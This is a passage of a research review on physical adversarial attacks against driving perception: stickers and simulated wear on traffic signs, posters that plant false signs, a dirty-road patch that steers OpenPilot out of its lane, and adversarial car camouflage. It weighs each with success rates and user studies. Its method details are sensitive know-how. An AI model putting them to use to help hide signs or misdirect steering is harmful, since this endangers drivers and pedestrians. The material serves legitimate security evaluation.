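The team built two classifiers. One recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, was 95.7% accurate. For the stationary tests, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car, filmed from about 250 feet away until they passed the sign, at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the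 classifier gave the specific wrong label the attacker wanted.

| Design | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a stop sign with subtle changes all over | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped as the words LOVE and HATE | American | 66.67% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |
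| Poster of a right-turn sign with a changed arrow | American | 73.33% | – |

Limiting the change to stickers weakened the attack. The abstract stickers fooled the American classifier from all 15 positions, as the poster did, but the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was about 62%, compared with 81% for the poster. Forcing the pattern into readable words weakened the attack further. The LOVE and HATE stickers failed from five positions, and from four of those the classifier still recognised the stop sign.

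These tests were easier than a real drive. The team cropped every picture to the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When they cropped more randomly, the abstract stickers produced the intended label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The label was wrong at least 90% of the time. The attacks were also white-box, and the drive-by test used a phone rather than a car's own recognition system.

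Eykholt and colleagues assumed that people would read the signs correctly and find nothing suspicious, but they didn't test either assumption. A stop sign with a few stickers on it is very probably still readable, but it is less clear whether drivers take the stickers for graffiti.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) shows the risk of treating those two questions as one. Earlier researchers had altered a few pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, found that people still labeled them correctly, and concluded that people couldn't perceive the changes. In the 2018 experiment, participants had to pick out the machine's wrong label for such digits, and 89% did so more often than chance. People can evidently read a digit correctly and still see what might mislead a machine.

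Later work has made the stickers simpler to use without filling this gap. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes plain black and white stickers that work in the same position on any sign, so an attacker doesn't need a new pattern for each one. It tested them on Street View images instead of altering real signs.

### Wear and tear

Signs also fade, crack and rust, and drivers rarely suspect sabotage when they see such damage. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to redraw undamaged signs as damaged ones, using 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. A list of numbers, called a style code, determines what damage the generator draws.

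The attack starts with a random style code and draws a damaged sign that the classifier still recognises. It then tries 30 similar codes and succeeds if any of them makes the classifier give a wrong label, whichever label that is. Otherwise, it keeps the code that lowered confidence the most and searches a wider range around it. This continues for up to 15 rounds, so the attack needs at most 450 pictures and access to the classifier's confidence scores.

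During training, the team penalised the generator for changing a sign's content. But the later search has no such penalty and no mask over the legend, and its only objective is to lower confidence in the right answer. It could succeed by wearing away part of a digit, and then people might misread the sign too.

Across eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on an average of 91% of images in one dataset and 93% in the other. A simulated laser beam succeeded on 70% and 60%, and a simulated shadow on 81% and 73%. Allowing more damage raised the attack's success rate but lowered the structural similarity (SSIM) between the altered sign and the clean one. The team chose the upper limit on damage so that the attack would succeed on about 98% of test images, without first setting a standard for how the signs should look.

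Irshad and colleagues call this a trade-off between strength and realism, but SSIM measures only strength well. A sign with real rust looks realistic but would score low because it differs from a clean one. A falling score shows that the attack needs heavier damage, which may or may not look less natural.

The rating study is better evidence on realism. Each of 32 participants saw ten groups of four pictures. Each group contained a real sign and versions altered by the laser, the shadow and the simulated wear. The order was random, and participants didn't know which method had produced which picture. They rated each picture from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), with no time limit.

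| Picture | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 | 1.13 |
| Simulated wear | 3.66 | 1.26 |
| Shadow | 1.66 | 1.03 |
| Laser | 2.17 | 1.23 |

Participants rated simulated wear as clearly more natural than the laser or the shadow, and within about half a point of the real signs, which the paper describes as a close match. A Friedman test showed that the four kinds of picture did not all get the same ratings, but not that people rated the worn signs like real ones. The study also left out reflected light, the strongest competing attack in the success tests. All participants were between 23 and 35, and 17 of the 32 had a background in computer vision.

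Nobody asked the participants what the signs said, so the ratings are evidence that the damage is inconspicuous but not that the signs are legible.

The physical evidence is weaker, because the paper shows photographs in which the classifier erred but gives no success rate. The team printed a clean and an altered 50 speed-limit sign and photographed them indoors and outdoors from several distances and angles. An attacker who wanted the exact computed pattern of damage would have to print or paint it, because weather wouldn't reproduce it. The paper nonetheless presents the damage as developing naturally over time.

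Real damage to signs is a problem even without an attacker. A classifier trained on ordinary pictures correctly identified 90.1% of signs with real damage. Adding simulated wear to the training pictures raised this to 95.4%, while adding standard distortions such as blur and fog raised it to 93.4%. The simulated wear therefore resembles real damage closely enough to be useful in training.

### Tests on commercial cars

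*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The changes were tailored to speed-limit signs so that people would be less likely to notice them. One success doesn't show how common the weakness is. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling brands in the United States.

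The team tried three attacks meant to stop a system from detecting a sign: the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues and two later attacks called SIB and FTE. The cars' recognition models are secret, so the team computed each pattern on a public model, hoping it would also work on the cars. Using three attacks on two public models gave six patterns for each type of sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits (one did both), which made 30 combinations of pattern and car.

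The team set up the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove towards each one at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, and repeated every combination three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign correctly.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
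|---|---|---|
| Stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, and each occurred in all three runs. The stickers worked every time on one car despite having the lowest success rate in the original papers, and FTE, which had the highest, worked on none. The published success rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on a given car, and they were far too high on average.

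Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the original teams hadn't published their code, which is a reason for caution about these results. But on the original models, two of the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as their papers reported and the third did better, so poor rebuilding probably doesn't explain the failures.

The team found another possible reason. They showed a sign to a parked car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. If a car remembers a sign after one clear look, an attack that hides the sign has to work during the whole approach. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for a clear look, and the attack works in each with probability x. If the stretches are independent, then

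$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=x^m\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m$$

With five stretches and x = 0.85, the sign stays hidden only 44% of the time. A false sign needs to fool the car only once, so even with x = 0.5 it succeeds about 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to their own outdoor measurements. With full access to the model, the sticker method hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. They estimated a 6.6% chance that it would hide the sign throughout the approach.

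Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because all six patterns also failed on a car that showed no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled did have one. Differences between the public models and the cars' own models probably matter at least as much.

### Signs that only the car sees

Ma and colleagues tried the easier task of making a car detect a false sign. They designed posters that a car would detect as a traffic sign but people would take for street art or advertising. In tests with a 5 km/h speed limit and a children-crossing sign, two commercial cars from leading brands displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. This fits the calculation above, since one mistaken detection is enough. The attacks that Wang and colleagues found to fail had to hide a real sign, so the two results don't conflict.

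Unlike a sticker on a stop sign, which has to leave the word readable, this poster works only if people do not read it as a sign at all. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether pictures contained a real sign, and 90% said yes for an ordinary sign and 21% for the team's posters. Only 41% thought the posters were likely to appear in daily life, compared with 63% for an earlier kind of generated picture with the word STOP in it. However, 68% saw a real stop sign in the earlier kind.

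Lighting also affected how well the stop-sign poster worked. In outdoor tests with an ordinary detector, it worked in 85.4% of frames on sunny days and 47.8% at night. The speed-limit poster worked in more than 96% of frames in both conditions.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that altered signs pose a special danger to self-driving cars. These cars already have to handle intersections where a stop sign is missing, pedestrians whose shirts have road signs on them, and detectors that sometimes miss ordinary signs. This is a fair objection to the claim that a few stickers would cause a crash. It is less reassuring for a driver-assistance system that only displays the speed limit, because the driver may trust a wrong display.

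### Unlawful even when readable

Section 1115 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Interference with official traffic-control devices, railroad signs or signals* (2016), forbids anyone without lawful authority to alter, deface, cover or otherwise interfere with an official traffic-control device or any part of it. "Deface" includes using paint, ink or similar material to "otherwise change the external appearance of an object". The section has no exception for signs that remain readable, and it doesn't require proof that a driver or a machine misread one.

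On a plain reading, this applies to both kinds of alteration. A sticker covers part of the sign even if it leaves the word STOP untouched, and painted rust changes the sign's external appearance even if no passer-by notices that it is fake. Section 21464 of California's Vehicle Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, fits stickers even more directly because it forbids attaching "any material or substance" to an official traffic-control device without lawful authority.

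Unlike a sticker on a sign, a poster on the back of a van or a picture on a T-shirt doesn't alter the official sign. Ma and colleagues claim that their posters don't violate traffic regulations, but they cite no law for this, and rules other than those against defacing signs might apply.

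## A road patch that must leave the lane lines visible

Automated lane centering steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road and take over if the system makes a mistake. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested whether a large patch that looks like a dirty road repair could make such a car leave its lane before the driver could react. They required the patch to show the real lane lines in their real positions, so people would still see the correct lane.

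Sato and colleagues targeted OpenPilot, open-source software from Comma.ai that uses a dashcam to add lane centering to many existing cars. Its neural network finds points along the left and right lane lines. The software fits curves to these points, plans a path between them and calculates a steering angle. Researchers at Tencent had already made a Tesla follow a false line of big white dots, but on a road without lane lines. Sato and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on ordinary marked roads.

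### Misleading the car for a whole second

OpenPilot analyses 20 camera frames per second and can change the steering angle by at most 1.25° per frame. At 45 mph, an error in one frame moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. Changing the steering angle by 20° takes at least 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, so the patch has to mislead the network repeatedly. Each time it succeeds, the car turns slightly, which changes the next camera frame.

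Averaging over random viewpoints, the usual method for physical objects, ignores this sequence. The team instead calculated where each wrong steering command would put the car, and warped recorded camera images to show the road from there. This method beat random viewpoints by a margin of more than 50%. In simplified form, the attack solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\;-s\sum_{t}\sum_{d}\rho_t'(d)\;+\;\lambda\,\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

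Here ρ_t(d) is the sideways position of the planned path at distance d ahead in frame t, and ρ′ is its slope. The sign s is +1 for an attack to the left and −1 for one to the right. The first term bends the planned path, and the second penalises the change Δ to the patch's plain asphalt colour, so a larger λ gives a cleaner-looking patch.

### Four limits on the dirt

The first limit is that the attack may only lighten the asphalt, without adding any hue, because dirt on roads is mostly dust and white stains. This rules out dark marks such as oil and the bright colours of many other adversarial patches.

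The second limit keeps the lane lines visible. The patches were up to 5.4 metres wide and a standard highway lane is 3.6 metres wide, so a patch could cover the lines on both sides. Where it did, the team drew the same lines on top of it. In an earlier short paper, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), they had kept the patch off the lines. The rule mainly helps the attacker, because a patch without lane lines would look less like legitimate roadwork and a road crew would be more likely to remove it.

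A brightness limit keeps every stain darker than the lane lines, so the lines still stand out. If the asphalt has a brightness of 100 and the paint 152, a stain can be anything from 100 to 151. Within that range, the λ penalty favours darker stains, which are harder to see.

The last limit caps the share of the patch's pixels that the attack may alter. The designer sets this cap, which is 50% in the main tests, and the remaining pixels keep the plain asphalt colour.

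Apart from the λ penalty, these are hard limits, which the method enforces after every update.

### What tighter limits cost

The team took 40 ten-second clips from recordings of a Toyota RAV4 in California, half on highways and half on local roads, all with a clear path ahead. They attacked each clip once to the left and once to the right, which gave 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car touched the lane line within 2.5 seconds, which required it to move 0.735 metres sideways on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road with narrower lanes.

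The paper's first version, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), reports the two kinds of road separately. Average brightening is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Penalty λ | Road | Success | Average time to leave the lane | Average brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (cleanest look) | Highway | 92.5% | 0.90 s | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | Local | 100% | 0.95 s | 0.015 |
| 0.001 | Highway | 100% | 0.87 s | 0.036 |
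| 0.001 | Local | 100% | 0.93 s | 0.037 |
| 0.0001 (dirtiest look) | Highway | 100% | 0.85 s | 0.069 |
| 0.0001 | Local | 100% | 0.92 s | 0.074 |

Cutting the average brightening to a fifth made the attack fail in three more of the 40 highway scenarios and take less than a twentieth of a second longer. The later version of the paper reports an overall success rate of about 97.5% at the cleanest setting. At every λ, the brightest pixel was about 0.2 brighter than the asphalt, or about 51 levels out of 255, which suggests that a few stains always reached the brightness limit. The penalty made the patch less dirty overall but didn't remove its most visible spots.

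The team also tested how much of the road the patch had to cover. They divided an area 5.4 metres wide and 36 metres long into 15 pieces and used only the most important ones. The attack's success rate was 100% with all 15 pieces, 98.8% with 12, 93.8% with eight and 76.3% with six. With six, the car took an average of 1.63 seconds to leave the lane.

The paper says that the attack would be easier without the lane lines but doesn't say by how much, and it doesn't report the effect of the colour limit separately. The results show that a patch can succeed under all four limits together, and that tightening the penalty weakens the attack only slightly.

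### A simulator, a paper road and a real car

In a driving simulator, OpenPilot steered towards a concrete barrier at 65 mph and towards an oncoming truck at 45 mph. The car hit the obstacle in all 100 runs of each scenario, after an average of 0.97 seconds for the barrier and 1.36 seconds for the truck. In the first version of the paper, the car missed the barrier twice, and the simulated patch was 96 metres long, much longer than the patches in the main tests.

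Putting a patch on a public road would have been illegal and dangerous, so the team printed a road and a patch on paper at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's dashcam at them. The attack was designed to produce a steering angle of 23.4° to the left. The system output 22.3° to the left with the patch and 0.9° to the right without it. The patch produced more than 20° in 12 kinds of lighting, but the brightest was 1,210 lux, about the level of an overcast midday, while bright sunlight is around 111,000 lux. The tests also didn't include headlights, under which a printed lane line may look quite different from reflective road paint.

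*Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, a 2021 workshop paper by Sato, Shen and colleagues, reports the real-car test. The team drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 mph on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They fed the lane-centering software the false lane lines that a patch had produced in simulation, so there was no patch on the road itself. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones. Its collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic brakes never engaged.

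Each test covers something the others leave out, but none combined a full-size printed patch with a moving car. The Camry run shows what happens after the network has made the mistake, while the evidence that a real patch causes the mistake comes from a stationary camera pointed at a patch printed on paper.

### What 100 people said they would do

Sato and colleagues took a driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds from a California handbook for commercial drivers. It consists of 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. This was the lowest of the official figures they considered, and British guidance uses 3 seconds. The figures are for braking, but the team argued that someone whose car is steering itself takes about as long to grab the wheel.

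A driver who waits for the car to swerve is too late, because the car leaves the lane about a second after the patch takes effect. To keep the car in the lane, an average driver would have to start reacting at least 1.5 seconds before the swerve. At 45 mph, the patch would then be about 37 metres away, and the driver's only warning would be how the patch looks.

The user study tested whether that appearance was enough to make people take over. The team recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported driving experience, and 79 had used at least one lane-centering system. Their average age was 32.3, and 56% were men.

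Participants first watched videos explaining lane centering. The team told them that the survey was about drivers' decisions on different road surfaces, such as patches and scratches, and did not mention attacks. Participants then imagined that the system was steering while they looked at still pictures of a local road from the driver's seat. The pictures showed the view 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 seconds before the car would leave its lane. For each picture, they said whether they would take over to avoid danger. They did this for patches at all three levels of dirtiness, a plain patch without stains, and the original road. The team accepted only people who said they would not take over on the original road.

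| Patch | Share who would take over |
|---|---|
| Dirtiest, at 3 and 2.5 seconds | less than 20% |
| Dirtiest, at 1 second | less than 25% |
| Two cleaner levels, at 3 and 2.5 seconds | less than 15%, similar to the plain patch |

More people chose to take over when the patch was closer or dirtier. But even with the dirtiest patch, more than 80% would have left the system in control at the last moment when an average driver could still prevent the lane departure.

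### Judging a picture and noticing a patch at speed

The question combined whether people saw the stains with whether they considered them dangerous. Someone may have seen them clearly and decided that a dirty road was no reason to take over. The study is therefore good evidence that the patch is inconspicuous, but it does not show that it is imperceptible. Nobody asked participants where the lane lines were, so the study didn't test legibility.

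A real driver would probably notice less than the participants did. The participants were looking at still pictures in a survey about road surfaces, while a driver whose car steers itself may be looking elsewhere. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. Sato and colleagues also expect fewer drivers to take over on a highway, where the patch is further away at the same moment.

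Other features of the study may have made the take-over rate too low. The survey excluded the most cautious drivers, those who would take over even on an ordinary road, and the workshop paper acknowledges that this may have biased the sample. Respondents also faced no risk in answering "no", while a driver approaching 36 metres of stained road at 45 mph might put both hands on the wheel just in case.

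The workshop paper considers a related objection, that an odd-looking patch could alert drivers and shorten their reaction time. It argues that alertness shortens only the time needed to recognise a hazard. The driver still needs 0.75 seconds to move, which leaves 0.25 seconds to recognise that the car is swerving. This argument is weaker for a driver whose hands are already on the wheel, because they have already made much of the movement.

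In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how much a quick driver could help. They ran a newer OpenPilot, version 0.9.7, in a simulator and altered its steering path by amounts based on the earlier patch results. A simulated driver steered back to the middle of the lane after a lane-departure warning, or when the car came within half a metre of a lane line. Without any intervention, every run with altered steering ended in an accident.

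| Simulated reaction time | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% |

The simulated driver prevented almost half of the accidents, which seems to contradict the claim that 2.5 seconds is too slow. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react can't prevent a departure that takes one second, so either these cars drifted more slowly or the driver started correcting earlier. Earlier correction is plausible because OpenPilot came within half a metre of a lane line in four of the six driving scenarios even without an attack. The experiment supports the ordinary advice to stay alert, but it can't show whether people would notice the patch, because the simulated driver followed fixed rules based only on the car's position.

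None of these experiments tested how unsuspecting drivers respond to a patch, in a car or a simulator. The timing evidence is fairly convincing that most people who wait for the swerve will react too late. It is much less certain how many would become suspicious beforehand, and a survey of still pictures can give only a rough idea.

### Which systems the result still covers

Sato and colleagues tested three versions of OpenPilot's lane-detection network, the newest from December 2019. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time on the version they were designed for, but only 63% of the time on average on the other versions, even though all three came from the same company. These results are a poor basis for predicting how the attack would work on Tesla's or General Motors' systems, which the team couldn't test because their software isn't public.

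In the 2025 simulation, Chen and colleagues altered the network's output directly. This tested what happens after an error, but not whether a dirty patch would still cause one in current versions of OpenPilot. A car that compares the lane lines it detects with a detailed stored map might also identify the false ones, although Sato and colleagues noted that driver-assistance systems generally had no such maps at the time.

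Newer driving software may fail in other ways. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patch attacks on research systems that generate the car's whole path from camera images. In a test on one recorded drive, the patches mainly caused frontal collisions, and the cars never left the road or entered a lane in the wrong direction. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the dirty-patch result but warns that an attack can fool one component more than 70% of the time without affecting how the car drives. That warning applies less to the original OpenPilot tests, which ran the full steering software in a simulator, than to any assumption that the patch would work on a different system.

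Later attacks also use objects that look ordinary on a road. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that imitate a road surface and make a detector report objects that aren't there. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses ordinary traffic cones, which need no printed pattern. The attacker must first tamper with the pictures used to train the lane detector, so that it learns to make a mistake whenever a cone is in view. In 100 photographs taken on closed roads by day and night, the cones worked 57% of the time.

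## Patterned vehicles and how natural people find them

A car's bodywork carries no words or symbols that people need to read, so an adversarial pattern can cover the doors, roof and bonnet without making anything illegible. The car only has to look normal to people. Attackers need to cover this much of the car because, as with clothing, a camera may be on any side.

Most cars are one plain colour, but people are used to seeing taxis and delivery vans covered in advertising. A designer therefore has more freedom with a vehicle than with a stop sign, though probably less than with a T-shirt.

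### Fitting a pattern to a curved surface

Designers work on a computer model of the car. The model has a mesh of small triangles that forms the body's shape, and a texture, a flat image that holds the colours. Each corner of a triangle matches a point in the texture. Suppose a triangle's corners match (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6). A spot nearest the first corner, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, takes its colour from the texture at (0.25, 0.3), the weighted average of the three points.

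A program called a renderer repeats this for every visible spot and draws the car as a camera would see it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, write this as

$$I=R\big((M,T),\,c\big)$$

where M is the mesh, T the texture, c the viewing conditions, R the renderer and I the resulting picture. The attack leaves the car's shape alone and changes only T. Because the renderer can calculate how the picture would respond to a change at any point of the texture, the attacker can trace a model's score back to the paint. Wang and colleagues placed a car at 155 spots in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and took 100 pictures at each spot from various distances, heights and directions. They used 12,500 of the pictures to design the pattern and 3,000 to test it.

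### Free patterns, chosen pictures and decals

The designer of a free pattern doesn't specify what it should resemble. CAMOU, an earlier vehicle camouflage that several studies use for comparison, depicts nothing in particular.

Other designers start from an ordinary picture and make the attack stay close to it. Wang and colleagues used a smiling face, on the reasoning that people accept a painting on a car more easily than a meaningless distortion. They also reasoned that people recognise a picture mainly by its outlines, so their penalty protects the outlines most:

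$$L_e=\big\|(\beta E+1)\odot(T_{adv}-T_0)\big\|_2^2$$

T₀ is the car with the original picture on it, and T_adv is the car with the altered one. E is 1 on the picture's edges and 0 elsewhere, and β is 8. A change on an edge is multiplied by 9 before squaring, so it counts 81 times as much as the same change elsewhere. The full calculation adds a smoothness penalty and a term that draws the model's attention away from the car.

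An attacker can also copy a picture's style without its layout. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced *AdvCam*, which runs a reference image through a neural network and records which visual features tend to occur together. Suppose one feature responds to stripes and another to red, and the network checks four places. If stripes score 1, 1, 0, 0 and red also scores 1, 1, 0, 0, multiplying the scores at each place and adding the results gives 2. Moving the red stripes to the last two places still gives 2, but separating the red from the stripes gives 0. A Gram matrix lists these totals for every pair of features, and the style penalty is the difference between the reference image's matrix and the attack's. The pattern can therefore have the texture of rust or tree bark while its details go wherever they best mislead the model.

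A decal adds a mask, which keeps the pattern inside a chosen outline and leaves the rest of the car's paint unchanged. Duan and colleagues let the attacker choose the region. They didn't test decals on cars, but they hid attacks in a price tag and in a cartoon logo on a sports jersey. In one digital example they altered only the posters on the wall behind a parked minivan, and a classifier then labelled the minivan a traffic light.

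Confining the pattern to a smaller area makes the attack less successful. In tests on 2,000 photographs of everyday things, enlarging the region from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120 raised the success rate by up to 40%. Giving the attack ten times as much weight relative to appearance raised it by up to 20%. A designer who wants a small decal would have to make up for the lost area with a stronger pattern, which would probably look stranger.

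### Everyday objects in a natural style

Duan and colleagues tested their images on people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The images showed bins, backpacks, cannons, jerseys and mailboxes, not cars. The team altered 150 photographs with each of three methods. *AdvCam* gave the object the style of another object of the same kind. A second method changed every pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255, and a third put a plain adversarial patch on the object. After removing failed attacks, the team had 122 styled images, 132 with small pixel changes and 101 with patches.

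The 130 participants made 1,953 judgements, about 15 each. They saw one image at a time and chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".

| Method | Called natural and realistic | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Style transfer (*AdvCam*) | 80.7% | 1.53 |
| Small change to every pixel | 77.3% | 1.53 |
| Plain patch | 19.0% | 1.68 |

The large gap between the patch and the other two is convincing, but the styled images' 3.4-point lead over the small changes has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it isn't convincing. Duan and colleagues claim only that the styled images are as stealthy as the small changes. That is a fair reading, and equal stealth is still impressive for an attack that can change a pixel by any amount.

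The study lacks a set of untouched photographs for comparison. If people call ordinary photographs natural 82% of the time, the styled images are nearly perfect, but if the figure is 98%, people noticed something wrong in about one styled image in six. The styled images were also easy to make natural, since a backpack with another backpack's texture still looks like a backpack. It is harder to make a car with a cartoon on its door look natural.

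### Four camouflages on a car

Wang and colleagues painted a simulated car with their own pattern and with three earlier ones, CAMOU, MeshAdv and UPC. They showed the cars to 106 participants online, who scored the naturalness of each pattern from 1 to 10. Participants also tried to identify what the patterns depicted by choosing from eight options, including "I cannot tell what it is". The team left CAMOU out of this task because it has no subject to identify.

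| Pattern | Naturalness | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 60.4% | 49.6% |
| MeshAdv | 43.4% | 36.6% |
| UPC | 40.6% | 27.4% |
| CAMOU | 39.6% | – |

The paper interprets the first figure to mean that 60.4% of participants found the pattern natural-looking. But participants gave scores from 1 to 10, and the paper doesn't explain how those became percentages. If the team divided the average score by ten, 60.4% means an average of about 6 out of 10, which doesn't show how many people found the pattern natural-looking. The order of the four patterns is clear either way. As in Duan's study, there was no unaltered car or car with a harmless painting for comparison.

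Protecting the original picture weakened the attack only slightly. Without the protection, the four classifiers in the simulated tests recognised the car 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points less often. But the protection was also weak, raising similarity to an unattacked image, measured by SSIM, only from 0.69 to 0.76.

In a side experiment that deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, the team ran the calculation with the appearance penalties but no attack, and the picture on the car came out almost unchanged.

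| Classifier | Plain car | Car with harmless picture | Car with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 74.4% | 59.9% | 39.9% |
| VGG-19 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.5% | 47.9% | 32.5% |
| DenseNet | 71.9% | 75.1% | 55.4% |

The figures are the share of pictures the classifier labeled correctly. For ResNet-152, the harmless smiling face accounts for more than 60% of the fall from 73.5% to 32.5%. The same face made VGG-19 and DenseNet more accurate. An unusual paint job can confuse a classifier by itself, so a study that compares its attack only with a plain car may attribute to the calculated pattern a drop in accuracy that any picture would have caused.

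For a physical test, the team printed the patterns, stuck them to a toy car and took 144 photographs. The classifiers' accuracy fell again, but the score of the detector YOLOv5 fell only from 100% to 92.4%, compared with a fall from 92.1% to 72.6% in the simulator.

### Ratings and eye movements for 2,688 pictures

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out to replace such one-off tests with a common benchmark. They surveyed 48 physical attacks, 20 of which were described in their papers as looking natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 papers included no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it on people.

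Their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset has seven versions of a simulated car. One is plain, one has a harmless painting, and the other five carry CAMOU, MeshAdv, UPC, *AdvCam* and the pattern by Wang and colleagues. The team rendered each version against two backgrounds, at two light levels, and from eight camera heights (pitch angles), four horizontal directions (yaw angles) and three distances, which gave 384 pictures per version and 2,688 in all.

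The 126 participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. Each sat about 70 cm from a 16-inch screen with an eye tracker in front of it, looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Everyone saw 320 pictures in eight sessions with short rests, which took up to 35 minutes. That gave 15 ratings per picture, and every picture still had at least 10 after quality checks. The eye tracker recorded about 60 points a second, which the team turned into a map of where people had looked.

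People gave the plain car an average naturalness rating of 3.93. The highest-rated attack, MeshAdv, averaged 2.77, so even it looked much less natural than the plain car. The plain car may have fallen short of the maximum rating because people could see that it came from a simulator.

People rated MeshAdv highest even though, unlike UPC, *AdvCam* and the method of Wang and colleagues, it doesn't tie its pattern to a natural image. This result doesn't fit well with the theory behind using chosen pictures, but the choice of picture did make some difference. Li and colleagues replaced the images the other three methods had used (a bird, a cartoon character and a smiling face) with a cat, which participants had rated best of ten options, and the ratings rose by 8.1%, 6.0% and 5.0%. They suggest that ratings depend on how well the subject goes with a vehicle. It is unclear why a cat would go with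 a car, but a further user study supported their suggestion.

Viewing conditions had a much larger effect. Cars looked more natural from further away, in brighter light, from a level camera and at a yaw angle of 90°. Changing the conditions alone could raise the rating by up to 34.7%, over four times the best improvement from changing the picture. Neither the background nor the model that the pattern was designed to fool had a significant effect.

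The conditions affected some patterns more than others. People rated UPC as more natural than *AdvCam* overall, but the order reversed at 10 metres and at two of the four yaw angles. Two teams following the same procedure could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they photographed the cars from different sides. Li and colleagues advise testing every pattern under several conditions, which seems like the minimum before anyone claims that their pattern looks best.

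Patterns were also rated less natural when more of people's gaze fell on the car, or when their gaze was more concentrated anywhere in the picture. The team measured concentration as the standard deviation of the gaze map. If a picture has four areas and people look at each equally, the values are all 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0. If they look at only one area, the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

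Li and colleagues propose designing patterns that steer people's eyes elsewhere. The correlation doesn't show that this would work, since people may stare at a car because it looks strange. Wang and colleagues designed their attack to escape human attention, but people's eye movements were not distinctive compared with those for the other attacks.

### How well an automatic score predicts people

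Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them. Because participants said in interviews that they often hesitated between two ratings, the network estimates the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. These probabilities distinguish a pattern that everyone rates 3 from one that half the people rate 1 and half rate 5. The network then uses them to calculate an average rating. The team also trained it to base its predictions on the parts of the picture where people had looked, because other networks often relied on irrelevant background details.

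They judged the network by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same n items:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people rank five pictures 1 to 5. If a score swaps the first two with each other and the last two with each other, its correlation with people's ranking is 0.8. If it puts people's favourite fourth and keeps the others in order, the correlation is 0.4.

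| Automatic score | Simulated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' network | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| HyperIQA, a general image-quality network trained on the same ratings | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |

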